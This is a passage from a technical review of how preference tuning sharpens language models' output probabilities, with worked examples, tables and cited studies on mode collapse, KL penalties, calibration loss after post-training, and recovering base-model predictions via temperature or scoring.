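Tuning therefore raises the starting probabilities of equally good answers to a power above 1. With α = 0.15 and β = 0.1, the power is 2.5. After renormalising, probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 become about 0.842, 0.149 and 0.010, and the entropy falls from 1.30 bits to 0.68. The reward gaps that produce this change are small, with A scoring 0.10 more than B and 0.27 more than C. The table shows the effect of a weaker penalty with the same rewards. Its last column gives the number of samples needed for a 95% chance of seeing C at least once.

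| β | Power | A | B | C | Entropy (bits) | Samples to see C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 1 | 0.600 | 0.300 | 0.100 | 1.30 | 29 |
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 0.842 | 0.149 | 0.010 | 0.68 | 313 |
| 0.05 | 4 | 0.940 | 0.059 | 0.0007 | 0.33 | about 4,100 |
| 0.025 | 7 | 0.992 | 0.008 | 0.000004 | 0.07 | about 850,000 |
| 0.01 | 16 | 0.99998 | 0.00002 | 4 × 10⁻¹³ | 0.0003 | about 8 trillion |

To test for the bias, Zhang and colleagues used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rate replies for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of replies that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then measured how likely each reply was under a base model. Raters tended to rate the more probable reply as more helpful. The fitted α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with Llama 3.1 405B and 0.65 ± 0.07 with GLM 4.5. Skobelev and colleagues add that collecting more preference data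 does not remove such a bias, because it comes from the raters' tastes rather than from sampling error.

The evidence that typicality predicts ratings seems strong, but it is much less clear how much typicality sharpens a real model. Equally correct replies can differ in quality, and a clearly written one may be both likelier and more useful. Zhang and colleagues also fitted α to the average log-probability per token, whereas the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a 100-token reply, an α of 0.57 on the per-token average is equivalent to only 0.0057 on the whole-reply log-probability. If the ratings and the reward share a scale, the power is 1.06 at β = 0.1 and 6.7 at β = 0.001.

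### When all the right answers earn the same reward

On tasks with checkable answers, every correct answer usually earns a reward of 1 and every wrong one 0. The formula then leaves the ratios between correct answers unchanged, whatever the value of β. If A, B and C are all correct, they keep their probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

GX-Chen and colleagues present this as a second cause of collapse, besides weak penalties combined with unequal rewards. They call a distribution multimodal only if all the high-reward answers have high probability. By this definition, the optimum has a single peak if the starting model strongly favours one correct answer, and lowering β can't change that. However, unchanged ratios are ideal for someone who wants to recover the starting model's predictions.

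Actual training does not seem to preserve the starting odds. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model to write either 1 or 2, with the same reward for both. In all but one of the runs with an ordinary KL penalty, the model ended up writing only one of the numbers, usually 1, which the starting model already favoured. The formula cannot explain such a complete collapse unless the starting odds were extreme.

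Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, offer a possible explanation by studying the path of training rather than its end point. In a simplified model that maximises average reward without a penalty, the log odds of A over B change at the rate

p(A) × advantage(A) − p(B) × advantage(B)

where an answer's advantage is its reward minus the policy's current average reward. Suppose A and B are correct and C is wrong. The average reward is 0.9, so A and B both have an advantage of 0.1. The log odds of A over B then rise at a rate of 0.6 × 0.1 − 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03, even though the two answers earn the same reward. The more common answer gets a bigger push, which makes it more common still.

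Sinha and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable and that a KL penalty only counteracts it. Their equation suggests limits to the claim that collapse is inevitable. As the model stops giving wrong answers, the advantages of the correct ones shrink towards zero, so the feedback weakens. With a KL penalty, if A and B earn equal rewards, their probabilities at the optimum are still 2 to 1. The argument applies best to training that uses little or no penalty, or that ends before reaching the optimum.

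They also tested a correction that divides each answer's reward by how often the answer occurs. In a two-dimensional grid with several equally good destinations, ordinary training converged on one. The corrected version reached them all and reduced the distance from the target distribution by 89%, but the reduction was only 29% in four dimensions.

GX-Chen and colleagues give unlikely good answers a bonus that exactly cancels their low starting probability. In the example, A, B and C would each end up at one third. Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a reward for entropy, so that the policy matches the raters' split. On its own, this made one small model produce garbled text, so they had to use the starting model again to decide which replies count as natural. Both methods can increase variety, but they do so by removing the starting model's probability ratios from the output,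 so a more diverse model's predictions are not necessarily easier to recover.

### Does the direction of the penalty matter?

Developers usually compute the KL penalty by averaging over replies from the tuned model ("reverse" KL), but they can average over replies from the starting model instead ("forward" KL). GX-Chen and colleagues argue that variety depends mainly on β, the rewards and the starting probabilities, contrary to the common belief that forward KL preserves variety and reverse KL destroys it. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), by contrast, argue that researchers have overlooked alternative penalties as a way to stop models from getting worse at solving problems within several attempts.

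The three-answer example gives both sides some support. The best policy under the forward penalty is

p(y) = β × p₀(y) ÷ (Λ − R(y))

where Λ is the constant that makes the probabilities sum to 1. With the rewards from the table and β = 0.01, A gets 97% of the probability, so the policy still has a single peak. But C keeps 0.4%, compared with 4 × 10⁻¹³ under the reverse penalty. The direction of the penalty matters little for the favourite and enormously for rare answers. Anyone who wants to reverse the tuning must also know which version the developer used. That may not be obvious even to the developer: GX-Chen and colleagues cite work suggesting that GRPO, a popular training algorithm, may have estimated the forward penalty by mistake.

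### Running the formula backwards

For the usual penalty, the starting probabilities follow from the tuned ones:

p₀(y) ∝ p(y) × exp(−R(y) ÷ β)

If typicality bias is the only cause of the change, this simplifies to raising the tuned probabilities to the power 1 ÷ γ. In the example, raising the exact tuned probabilities to the power 1 ÷ 2.5, or 0.4, gives 0.933, 0.467 and 0.156, and dividing these by their sum returns exactly 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The sharpening loses no information as long as the exact probabilities and the power are known.

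A moderate error in the assumed power makes the recovered probabilities moderately wrong. Assuming a power of 2 would give 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07, while assuming a power of 3 would give 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13. Both estimates rank the outcomes correctly, and the true probabilities lie between them.

Having only samples is a bigger problem. If we draw 100 samples from the tuned model, C is absent from about 38% of runs, appears once in 37% and appears twice in 18%. Counts of 84, 15 and 1 convert back to 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, which is almost exactly right, and counts of 83, 15 and 2 give 0.58, 0.29 and 0.13. But with counts of 85, 15 and 0, the estimate for C is zero whatever power we use. Before tuning, C would be missing from fewer than one in 30,000 such runs.

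For single-token answers, raising the temperature can reverse the change before sampling. A temperature of 2.5 raises the probabilities to the power 0.4, so sampling the tuned model reproduces the starting distribution. Even at a temperature of 2, C has a 7% chance on each draw, and 100 samples almost always include it. The method works less well for longer replies, because temperature acts on each token separately rather than on the reply as a whole. It also raises the probability of every nonsensical token in the vocabulary, which helps explain why text-davinci-002 broke down at a temperature of 1.9 when janus tried to restore its variety.

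### One policy, many possible predictions

So far we have assumed that we know how the reward depends on the starting probabilities. Without that knowledge, we can infer very little about the starting model from the tuned policy. Each row of this table leads to the same tuned probabilities of 0.842, 0.149 and 0.010 at β = 0.1. Only differences in reward matter, so we set A's reward to zero.

| Starting probabilities (A, B, C) | Rewards (A, B, C) |
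|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0, −0.10, −0.27 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0, −0.17, −0.45 |
| 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 | 0, −0.28, −0.63 |

In the second row, the starting model gave every answer the same probability, so the tuned model's preference for A comes entirely from the reward. In the third, the starting model gave C the highest probability. For any starting distribution that gives every answer some probability, some set of rewards produces the same tuned distribution. More samples or exact token probabilities from the tuned model don't help identify the starting distribution, because the tuned odds are a product of prediction and preference, and many combinations of the two give the same product.

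Knowing the reward and β is enough to recover the starting odds, but only if the reward is accurate. An error in a reward gap multiplies the recovered odds by exp(error ÷ β), so a smaller β, which narrows the output more, also magnifies the error more. To get the starting odds right to within a factor of two, the error must be below 0.07 at β = 0.1 and below 0.0007 at β = 0.001.

If we have the starting model but not the reward, we can solve for the reward gaps. In the example, comparing 0.842 and 0.149 with 0.6 and 0.3 shows that A's reward was 0.10 higher than B's. Anyone with the starting model can already read its predictions directly, but the comparison also tests whether tuning acted as a power. If we plot the log-probabilities after tuning against those before and the points fall on a straight line, it did, and the slope is γ. That slope might also apply to similar questions for which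 we don't have the starting probabilities.

Rewarding correct answers also has an effect close to raising the model's probabilities to a power and renormalizing. Suppose a model gives a claim probability q of being true and, before tuning, answers "Yes" with probability q. If a correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, the expected reward is q for "Yes" and 1 − q for "No". At β = 0.1, tuning raises the probability of "Yes" from 60% to 91.7%, or from 80% to 99.94%. The equivalent powers are 5.9 and 5.3, and at q = 0.95 the power is 4.1. Because the power varies with q, a single temperature would undo most of the sharpening but not all of it.

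As β approaches zero, all the probability moves to the answer with the highest reward. In the limit, every starting distribution that includes this answer leads to the same policy, so the starting distribution can't be recovered from the policy. If A and B instead tie for the highest reward, their 2 to 1 ratio survives in the limit, but all information about C is lost. In practice, information is lost well before β reaches zero. An answer with a probability of 4 × 10⁻¹³ will almost certainly never be sampled during training, so nothing directly adjusts its probability to the value the formula gives.

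### How far real training follows the formula

The formula describes the best solution to the objective, but some evidence suggests that real training doesn't reach it. For example, Kirk and colleagues found that per-input diversity fell when they raised β, so the optimum is a poor guide to what training did, at least in that experiment.

The starting model in the formula, against which developers apply the KL penalty, is usually the supervised fine-tuned model rather than the base model. A perfect inversion would therefore return the fine-tuned model's probabilities, including any narrowing from the supervised stage.

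The formula also treats each prompt separately, while a real model uses the same weights for all of them. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models to favour one side of questions about cultural values, such as individualism against collectivism. The models increasingly favoured that side by default, including on topics left out of training. They also became worse at answering from the other side when told to, more so with a weaker KL penalty. In most of these failures, the model also could not identify which of two answers fitted the requested view.

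When Dierking and colleagues then fine-tuned the models only on matching answers to views, the models regained much of their ability to take the other side but mostly kept their new default. The ability may have survived in the weights, or the models may have quickly relearned it. Either way, restoring it required changing the model. Skobelev and colleagues' fine-tuning on human answers also changed the model, and the distribution it produced need not match what the model predicted before tuning.

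### Who can see the token probabilities?

Exact inversion requires token probabilities. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own hardware can read all of them, but users of a commercial model depend on what the provider returns. OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its programming interfaces, describes an option that returns the log-probability of each token the model writes and up to 20 of the most likely alternatives at each position. It doesn't return probabilities for text the user supplies. According to the page, support for its options can vary between models, particularly for newer reasoning models.

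In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* on OpenAI's developer forum, users quote an error message for the GPT-5 series saying that token probabilities "are not supported with reasoning models", though one user did get some from GPT-5.1. Among later models, OpenAI lets users turn reasoning off for GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. It can't be turned off for GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so those two return no token probabilities if the restriction still applies.

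Even with full access to a reasoning model, we may learn little about its uncertainty from its token probabilities. Once the model has written "so the answer is A" in its reasoning, the probability of A in the final answer is close to 1, however uncertain the model was at the start. To estimate how often it would reach A, we have to sample the whole reasoning many times, so rare answers again take a lot of computation to observe.

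## Do token probabilities still match how often the model is right?

When a tuned model's token probabilities are available, we can check them against an answer key. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains the best-known check, a figure comparing GPT-4 before and after post-training on part of MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. For every question, OpenAI took the log-probability of each answer letter (A, B, C and D). It then sorted the letters into bins by probability and plotted how often the letters in each bin were correct. The base model's probabilities matched these frequencies almost perfectly, with an expected calibration error of 0.007. After post-training, the error rose to 0.074.

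OpenAI's plot includes the three letters the model doesn't choose. A probability near zero is usually about right for those letters, so counting them lowers the calibration error. If OpenAI's figure of 0.074 also counts all four letters, the post-trained GPT-4 was about as badly calibrated as a model that always puts a probability of 1 on one letter. Suppose such a model is right on 86% of questions, which is about what OpenAI reports for the GPT-4 base model on MMLU as a whole. The chosen letters are a quarter of the total, and their probability is too high by 0.14. The other three quarters have a probability of 0 but are correct 4.7% of the time. The calibration error is 0.25 × 0.14 + 0.75 × 0.047 = 0.07.

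The figure covers one model and one test, in which every answer is a single letter. It includes no checkpoint between the base model and the finished one, so it can't show which stage of training worsened calibration. A loss of knowledge is an unlikely explanation, because OpenAI found that the base and RLHF versions did equally well on average on multiple-choice exam questions.

### A temperature of 2.5

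A year earlier, a team at the AI company Anthropic had found a similar loss of calibration and a simple way to repair it. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) studied base models with up to 52 billion parameters. Calibration improved with model size, and the largest models were well calibrated on a wide range of multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. But even a base model's calibration depends on how the question is laid out. It improved when the prompt included example questions. The models were reluctant to choose "none of the above", and calibration got much worse when that replaced the last option.

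The RLHF versions of these models looked badly miscalibrated, but Kadavath and colleagues largely fixed the calibration on three different tests by applying a temperature of 2.5. That temperature undoes sharpening by a power of 2.5, which suggests that RLHF had raised the models' probabilities to roughly that power on each test.

Kadavath and colleagues described this as a quick experiment and warned that more intensive reinforcement learning might distort calibration in ways that adjusting the temperature can't repair. GPT-4 may be an example. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), a study of several RLHF models, fitted a temperature to GPT-4's answer probabilities and found that the adjusted probabilities were still much less well calibrated than the confidence GPT-4 stated in words.

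### The same test on newer models

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) tested six pairs of open-weight models on MMLU questions, each pair consisting of a base model and its post-trained version. It tested each post-trained model twice, once with the same plain prompt as the base model and once with its chat template, the markers that separate a user's message from the assistant's reply.

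| Model | Accuracy, base | Accuracy, post-trained with chat template | Calibration error, base | Calibration error, post-trained | Calibration error, post-trained with chat template |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.8% | 69.1% | 0.066 | 0.118 | 0.167 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 74.0% | 79.3% | 0.057 | 0.080 | 0.109 |
| Qwen3 4B | 67.7% | 73.0% | 0.043 | 0.240 | 0.242 |
| Qwen3 30B | 81.4% | 83.2% | 0.040 | 0.113 | 0.137 |
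| Gemma 3 4B | 49.5% | 58.1% | 0.062 | 0.384 | 0.421 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 73.0% | 74.5% | 0.103 | 0.223 | 0.245 |

On average, post-training added 0.13 to the calibration error and the chat template added another 0.03, so most of the increase comes from the changed weights rather than the prompt format. These errors are not on the same scale as GPT-4's. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues write that they scored all four options, but their numbers fit a measure that counts only the top answer. On that measure, a model that is always certain and is right 58% of the time has an error of 0.42, which is what Gemma 3 4B scored. Counting all four options would halve that error. Both Gemma models seem to have been nearly certain on almost every question.

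The researchers also showed the models an answer, asked whether it was correct, and measured the probability of the token "true". This probability was 16 percentage points higher on average when the answer appeared as the assistant's own reply than when it appeared in the user's message. Who gives an answer doesn't change whether it is correct, so this probability partly measures something other than correctness.

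*Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (Müller, Popovič and colleagues, 2026) extended OpenAI's experiment to models from five providers and to four multiple-choice tests. Many of the instruction-tuned models put nearly all their probability on one letter for almost every question, though Mistral's did not. Calibration errors were larger on multi-step problems than on factual recall.

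Reasoning models differed by provider. OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral settled on an option early in their reasoning and then gave it almost all the probability. DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 covered several options in their reasoning, kept some probability on each, and were often calibrated about as well as the base models or better. Müller and colleagues suspect differences in training explain this, but had no access to the details.

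Instruction tuning sometimes improves calibration. *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026) compared eight base models with their instruction-tuned versions on sorting 500 requests by purpose. Tuning increased calibration error for five models and reduced it for three, including Qwen2.5 3B and 7B, where it fell by roughly half. The prompts contained no examples, which may have left the task unclear to the base models. The base Qwen2.5 3B's error of 0.220 also left much more room for improvement than the errors of 0.04 to 0.10 on MMLU.

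### Confidence in a meaning

Most of these tests accept only a letter as an answer. Nakkiran and colleagues tested open-ended questions, using factual questions from TriviaQA and the harder SimpleQA, and mathematics problems from GSM8K and the harder OpenMathInstruct. Each prompt contained five examples, and the researchers drew 50 replies to each question at temperature 1. For most of the mathematics problems, a program extracted the final answer from each reply. A second language model grouped the other replies by meaning. The researchers took the share of replies in the largest group as the model's confidence.

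Their explanation for calibration in base models is that training should already have found any simple improvement, and this also applies to these groups. For example, if the largest group always has 70% of the probability but is right only 60% of the time, a simple improvement is to multiply the probability of every reply in it by 9/14 and then rescale all the probabilities to sum to 1, which lowers the group's share to 60%.

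The model writes one token at a time, however, so it has to make this correction token by token. For each possible next token, let g be the chance that the reply will end up in the largest group if the model writes that token. The correction is then

new probability of token ∝ old probability × (1 − g + g × 9/14)

Suppose a model's replies about the capital of France begin with "Paris" 35% of the time, "The" 50% and "Rome" 15%, and that 70% of the replies beginning with "The" go on to name Paris. The values of g are 1, 0.7 and 0, so the formula multiplies the three probabilities by 0.64, 0.75 and 1. After rescaling to sum to 1, they are 0.30, 0.50 and 0.20. The model can make this adjustment only if it can estimate, before writing the first word, how likely each opening is to lead to "Paris".

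Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small addition to the model could make the correction if these chances were available to it, but they don't prove that training will produce that addition. Their theory predicts calibration for base models that can estimate the distribution of their own answers. It doesn't predict calibration for models trained with RLHF, DPO or other rewards. It also doesn't predict it for replies that reason step by step, since the model often can't predict which answer its reasoning will lead to.

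They tested this in more than 650 evaluations of Qwen, Gemini, Mistral and Llama models, asking for a short phrase, a full sentence or step-by-step reasoning. Base models that answered in a phrase or a sentence were nearly always well calibrated, including some with under a billion parameters. Many instruction-tuned models were miscalibrated with all three kinds of reply, and they were usually overconfident.

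Base models were also miscalibrated when they reasoned step by step, and were underconfident on both mathematics sets. For example, if the right answer gets 30 of the 50 replies on every question and the other 20 are scattered across different answers, the model's confidence is 60% but its accuracy is 100%. The same base models were calibrated on these problems when they had to answer at once, so the cause is the reasoning rather than the mathematics. Instruction-tuned models with step-by-step reasoning were also underconfident on GSM8K, but overconfident on OpenMathInstruct.

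The researchers also tested the proposed mechanism more directly. They trained small add-ons to Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a GSM8K question alone, the distribution of the model's own answers. The more accurate an add-on's predictions were, the better calibrated the model tended to be. This is good evidence for the theory, although it comes from one model family and one set of problems.

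Müller and colleagues are more optimistic about sampling long answers. They drew ten replies with reasoning for each prompt from instruction-tuned and reasoning models, and report that the share of replies agreeing on an answer was well calibrated, unlike the other three measures they tried. But one of their main summaries is the correlation between confidence and accuracy across bins, which would still be 1 if accuracy were always 20 points below confidence. The correlation is therefore better evidence that accuracy rises with agreement than that 70% agreement means a 70% chance of being right.

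### Does the damage come from fine-tuning or from preferences?

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory suggests that supervised fine-tuning should harm calibration less than preference tuning, because it keeps the next-token penalty. They compared three versions of Mistral 7B: the base model, one with supervised fine-tuning, and one with DPO added. The DPO model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated.

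Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found nearly the opposite. They fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on either Alpaca, a set of instructions and replies generated by an OpenAI model, or OpenAssistant, a set written by volunteers. They measured calibration on ordinary text, on the names of people and things in Wikipedia text, and on MMLU. Fine-tuning generally made calibration worse, and Alpaca worsened it more than OpenAssistant did. Applying RLHF to the Alpaca model for three passes over the data did not make its calibration significantly worse.

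These results may be compatible. In almost all of Zhu and colleagues' fine-tuning runs, calibration got worse with more training. On MMLU, the OpenAssistant model was better calibrated than the base model after one pass through the data, but its calibration error then rose quickly. Next-token training favours calibrated probabilities only if the model keeps getting better at predicting new text. Repeated passes over a few thousand examples can make it assign too much probability to the replies it has seen. Zhu and colleagues think Alpaca harmed calibration more than OpenAssistant because its texts are more alike, but the two datasets differ in many other ways.

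Three features of the experiment weaken their finding that RLHF did little further harm to calibration. The model was already miscalibrated when RLHF began, the preferences came from GPT-4 rather than from people, and they ran RLHF with LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged. LoRA prevented most of the damage in their fine-tuning tests, so it may have limited the harm from RLHF as well.

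*BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested checkpoints of Olmo 2 from each stage of post-training on TriviaQA and found that all of them were less well calibrated than the base model. Both kinds of training can therefore worsen calibration, and how much each does so seems to depend on the data, the length of training and how many weights it changes.

### A distorted scale or a lost ranking

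Calibration error measures how far a model's probabilities are from how often it is right. For recovering a model's predictions, it matters at least as much whether the model gives higher probabilities to its right answers than to its wrong ones. Suppose a model gives 0.99 to each of seven right answers and 0.95 to each of three wrong ones. Its average confidence is 0.98 and its accuracy is 0.70, so it is badly overconfident, yet any cutoff between 0.95 and 0.99 perfectly separates the right answers from the wrong ones. A model that gives 0.70 to each of the same ten answers has a calibration error of zero, but its probabilities can't separate them.

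Ranking is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The overconfident model in this example scores 1, and the model that always gives 0.70 scores 0.5, the same as guessing. Adjusting the temperature can correct the first model's overconfidence, but it can't create a ranking for the second.

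Müller and colleagues warn that calibration error can hide this second problem when a model's confidence hardly varies. *Rational Tuning of LLM Cascades via Probabilistic Modeling* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini gave a confidence of exactly 1.0 on 45.7% of MMLU questions, and GPT-4o did so on 22.7%. Recalibration can replace that 1.0 with the model's actual accuracy on those questions, but it can't identify which of those answers are more likely to be wrong.

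Some ranking can survive post-training, as Llama 3.1 70B's Brier score on MMLU shows. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the model's confidence and the outcome (1 if it is right, 0 if it is wrong). It depends on both scale and ranking, and lower is better. The post-trained model with its chat template was right 79.3% of the time, so giving every answer a confidence of 0.793 would have produced a score of 0.164. The model scored 0.143 even though it was overconfident, so its probabilities must still carry information about which answers are right.

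Tuning can damage the ranking too. In *Mapping from Meaning*, Cox, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model with its chat version, which Meta trained with RLHF. They took 1,000 factual questions each from TriviaQA and Natural Questions and drew 12 answers to each question at temperature 0.6. They measured how widely the answers varied in meaning and used this to predict whether an answer was right. They call the result calibration, but the table gives AUROC, which measures only ranking. In the columns for six wordings, the model answered each of six paraphrases of the question twice.

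| Model | TriviaQA, one wording | TriviaQA, six wordings | Natural Questions, one wording | Natural Questions, six wordings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0.875 | 0.881 | 0.778 | 0.779 |
| Chat | 0.792 | 0.836 | 0.681 | 0.731 |

With one wording of each question, the chat model's AUROC was 8 to 10 points below the base model's. Paraphrasing the question closed about half of the gap but made almost no difference to the base model. The chat model's answers also depended more on the wording. With two wordings and six answers to each, differences between the wordings accounted for 32% of the variation in its answers on Natural Questions, compared with 26% for the base model. Some of the uncertainty that repeated sampling misses reappears when the question changes slightly. The comparison covers only one pair of models. The chat model also went through supervised fine-tuning, so RLHF may not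 be the only cause of the loss.

If tuning has sharpened a model's probabilities more in some subjects than in others, no single temperature will correct them all. Suppose a base model answers two-option questions in history and mathematics with 80% confidence and is right 80% of the time in both. Tuning then raises the odds to the power 1.5 in history and 4 in mathematics, which increases the model's confidence to 89% and 99.6%. A temperature of 2.5 changes these to 70% and 90%. The average confidence again matches the model's 80% accuracy, but the model is now underconfident in history and still overconfident in mathematics.

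Tan and colleagues' results suggest that real models can have both problems. They fitted temperatures to three post-trained models using questions with known answers. They also measured each base model's confidence in the tuned model's answers by averaging the probabilities the base model gave to each answer's tokens.

| Model and test | Calibration error, tuned | Calibration error, with temperature | Calibration error, base model's scores | Brier score, with temperature | Brier score, base model's scores |
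|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, TriviaQA | 0.173 | 0.023 | 0.031 | 0.170 | 0.172 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, TriviaQA | 0.341 | 0.090 | 0.112 | 0.185 | 0.179 |
| Olmo 2 7B, TriviaQA | 0.212 | 0.029 | 0.027 | 0.194 | 0.195 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, MMLU | 0.107 | 0.031 | 0.038 | 0.202 | 0.147 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, MMLU | 0.257 | 0.226 | 0.039 | 0.235 | 0.147 |
| Olmo 2 7B, MMLU | 0.247 | 0.171 | 0.047 | 0.228 | 0.172 |

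On TriviaQA, the temperature removed most of the calibration error, and the Brier scores were about as good as with the base model's probabilities, so tuning had mainly distorted the scale of the probabilities. On MMLU, the temperature also reduced Llama's calibration error to about the base model's level, but the Brier score was still much worse than with the base model's probabilities, at 0.202 against 0.147. Both scores are for the tuned model's answers and both sets of probabilities are well calibrated, so nearly all of the difference must come from the base model's probabilities being better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

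For Qwen and Olmo on MMLU, the fitted temperature hardly corrected even the scale. Different questions may have needed different temperatures, or the questions used for fitting may have been unlike those in the test. Using the base model's scores does not always work either. On Natural Questions, they left errors of 0.23 to 0.32, compared with 0.05 to 0.13 for a fitted temperature. One likely reason is that an average over tokens is not the probability of the answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 0.5 and 1, the average is 0.75, but the model would give that answer only half the time.

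The ranking that was missing from Llama's output on MMLU could still be recovered from its activations. Tan and colleagues trained a linear map from the tuned model's last layer of activations to the base model's, without using any correct answers, and passed the result through the base model's output layer. This gave a calibration error of 0.034 and a Brier score of 0.150, almost as good as running the base model. The method requires access to the activations and to the base model, so it is not behavioural extraction, but the result suggests that tuning changed how the model turns its internal state into probabilities more than it erased the information behind them.

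## Can a tuned model still predict text that it would not write?

The tests so far mostly used the model's own answers. A language model can also score text that someone else wrote. At each step, the program records the probability the model gave to the writer's next token, then adds that token to the text instead of one sampled from the model's distribution. If a tuned model gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.001, scoring reveals that number in a single pass, while sampling would take about a thousand draws to produce "Sydney" once.

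Scoring can also test a model's predictions in contexts that its own writing never produces. A tuned model may never begin a reply with "Woke up late again", but given a diary that begins this way, it still assigns probabilities to the next word. Preference tuning trains the model on replies to requests, not directly on such passages, so the base model's predictions for them might survive. Scoring requires token probabilities for text that the user supplies, so in practice it works mainly with open-weight models.

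Researchers usually report the result as perplexity:

perplexity = 2^(average penalty per token, in bits)

A perplexity of 10 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing evenly among ten tokens, so lower is better. Suppose again that people follow a phrase with "yes" 70% of the time. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.70 has a perplexity of 1.8 on both human text and its own samples. If tuning raises that probability to 0.95, perplexity falls to 1.2 on the model's own samples but rises to 2.5 on human text.

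### Human text and the model's own text

*Predicting vs. Acting* scored nine collections of text with Llama 2 and OLMo base models and with tuned versions of each. The collections included Wikipedia, scientific papers, chat data, and news stories published after the models were developed. The tuned models had higher perplexity on all nine. The chat result is the most surprising because tuning is supposed to prepare models for chat. The researchers then trained both kinds of model further on text from each collection, and the tuned models still did worse.

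On their own text, the tuned models gave the most likely token an average probability of nearly 0.9. The base models' average was well below 0.7 on both human text and their own. The researchers also counted the tokens with a probability above 10⁻⁸ at each position. On their own text, the tuned models had far fewer such tokens than the base models, but on human text they had slightly more.

The model's distributions are slightly wider on human text, so samples exaggerate the collapse. Samples show a model's distributions only in contexts produced by its own earlier choices, where those distributions tend to be narrowest. Suppose a text can open with A or B. After A, the model gives one token a probability of 0.95 and another 0.05, for an entropy of 0.29 bits. After B, it splits the probability evenly between two tokens, for an entropy of 1 bit. If the model opens with A 95% of the time, its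 average entropy over its own text is 0.32 bits. If people open with A only half the time, the same model's average over human text is 0.64 bits, twice as high.

A wide distribution can still predict text poorly. Perplexity on human text rose, so the tuned models must have put too much probability on the wrong tokens. The count is also a crude measure, because it gives a token with a probability of one in ten million the same weight as the most likely token.

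In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026) compared seven newer pairs of base and post-trained Llama, Mistral and Qwen models on five sets of conversations. They asked the post-trained models to continue as the human user and gave the base models only the dialogue. The base models, like the model that put 0.70 on "yes", had similar perplexity on human turns and on their own. The post-trained models had very low perplexity on their own turns and much higher perplexity on human ones. Similar perplexity alone doesn't prove that the base models predict well, since a model that always put 0.50 on "yes" would also have the same perplexity on both.

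One set of results seems to show a model predicting users' text better after post-training. *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025) scored models on what real users wrote to chatbots. On PRISM, a set of conversations about contested values, Llama 3 8B's perplexity fell from 90.0 before post-training to 40.3 after it (lower is better). With a short description of what the user wanted, it fell from 40.9 to 36.3. But on another set of conversations, the 8B base model did much worse than a 1B base model, at 98.3 against 37.7. A larger model is unlikely to have learned less about how people write, so the layout of the prompt probably raised its perplexity. The researchers had also chosen the post-trained models' instructions by testing several versions on similar conversations.

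Naous and colleagues then trained models on about 344,000 real conversations to write the user's side. This lowered the 8B base model's perplexity on PRISM from 90.0 to 14.9. Models that started from post-trained checkpoints improved less, which agrees with the results of further training in *Predicting vs. Acting*. Comparing base and post-trained models is more informative after this training than before it, because both have then learned the format.

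### Guessing the next word and the next move

Sharpening alone could explain a higher perplexity. If so, the tuned model would still rank the possible next tokens in the right order. *Predicting vs. Acting* tested this with a guessing game on LAMBADA, a set of story passages whose last word the model has to predict. The score depends only on how many wrong words the model ranks above the right one, so changing the temperature can't affect it.

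| Llama 2 model | Last word exactly right | Average number of wrong guesses |
|---|---|---|
| 7B, base | 68.4% | 7.6 |
| 7B, tuned | 56.7% | 10.0 |
| 70B, base | 67.6% | 6.2 |
| 70B, tuned | 66.5% | 8.6 |

Both tuned models ranked words less well than their base models, so tuning did more than sharpen the distribution. At 70B, however, it lowered accuracy by only one percentage point, so most of the damage was to the ranking of words below the top one. Those lower ranks matter for recovering a distribution, even if they hardly affect what the model writes.

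*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) reports a much larger test. It compared 120 base models with their tuned versions at predicting 10,050 choices that people made in games of bargaining, persuasion, negotiation and repeated cooperation. Each model read a game up to a decision and gave probabilities to words such as "accept" and "reject". The researchers then measured how strongly these probabilities correlated with what people did.

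The base model did better than the tuned model in 213 of 235 valid comparisons. It won five times as often when both received the same plain prompt, so its advantage does not come from the chat format. Telling the models to predict what a human would do didn't remove the advantage either. With that instruction, the base models won 105 of 108 comparisons in two of the game types.

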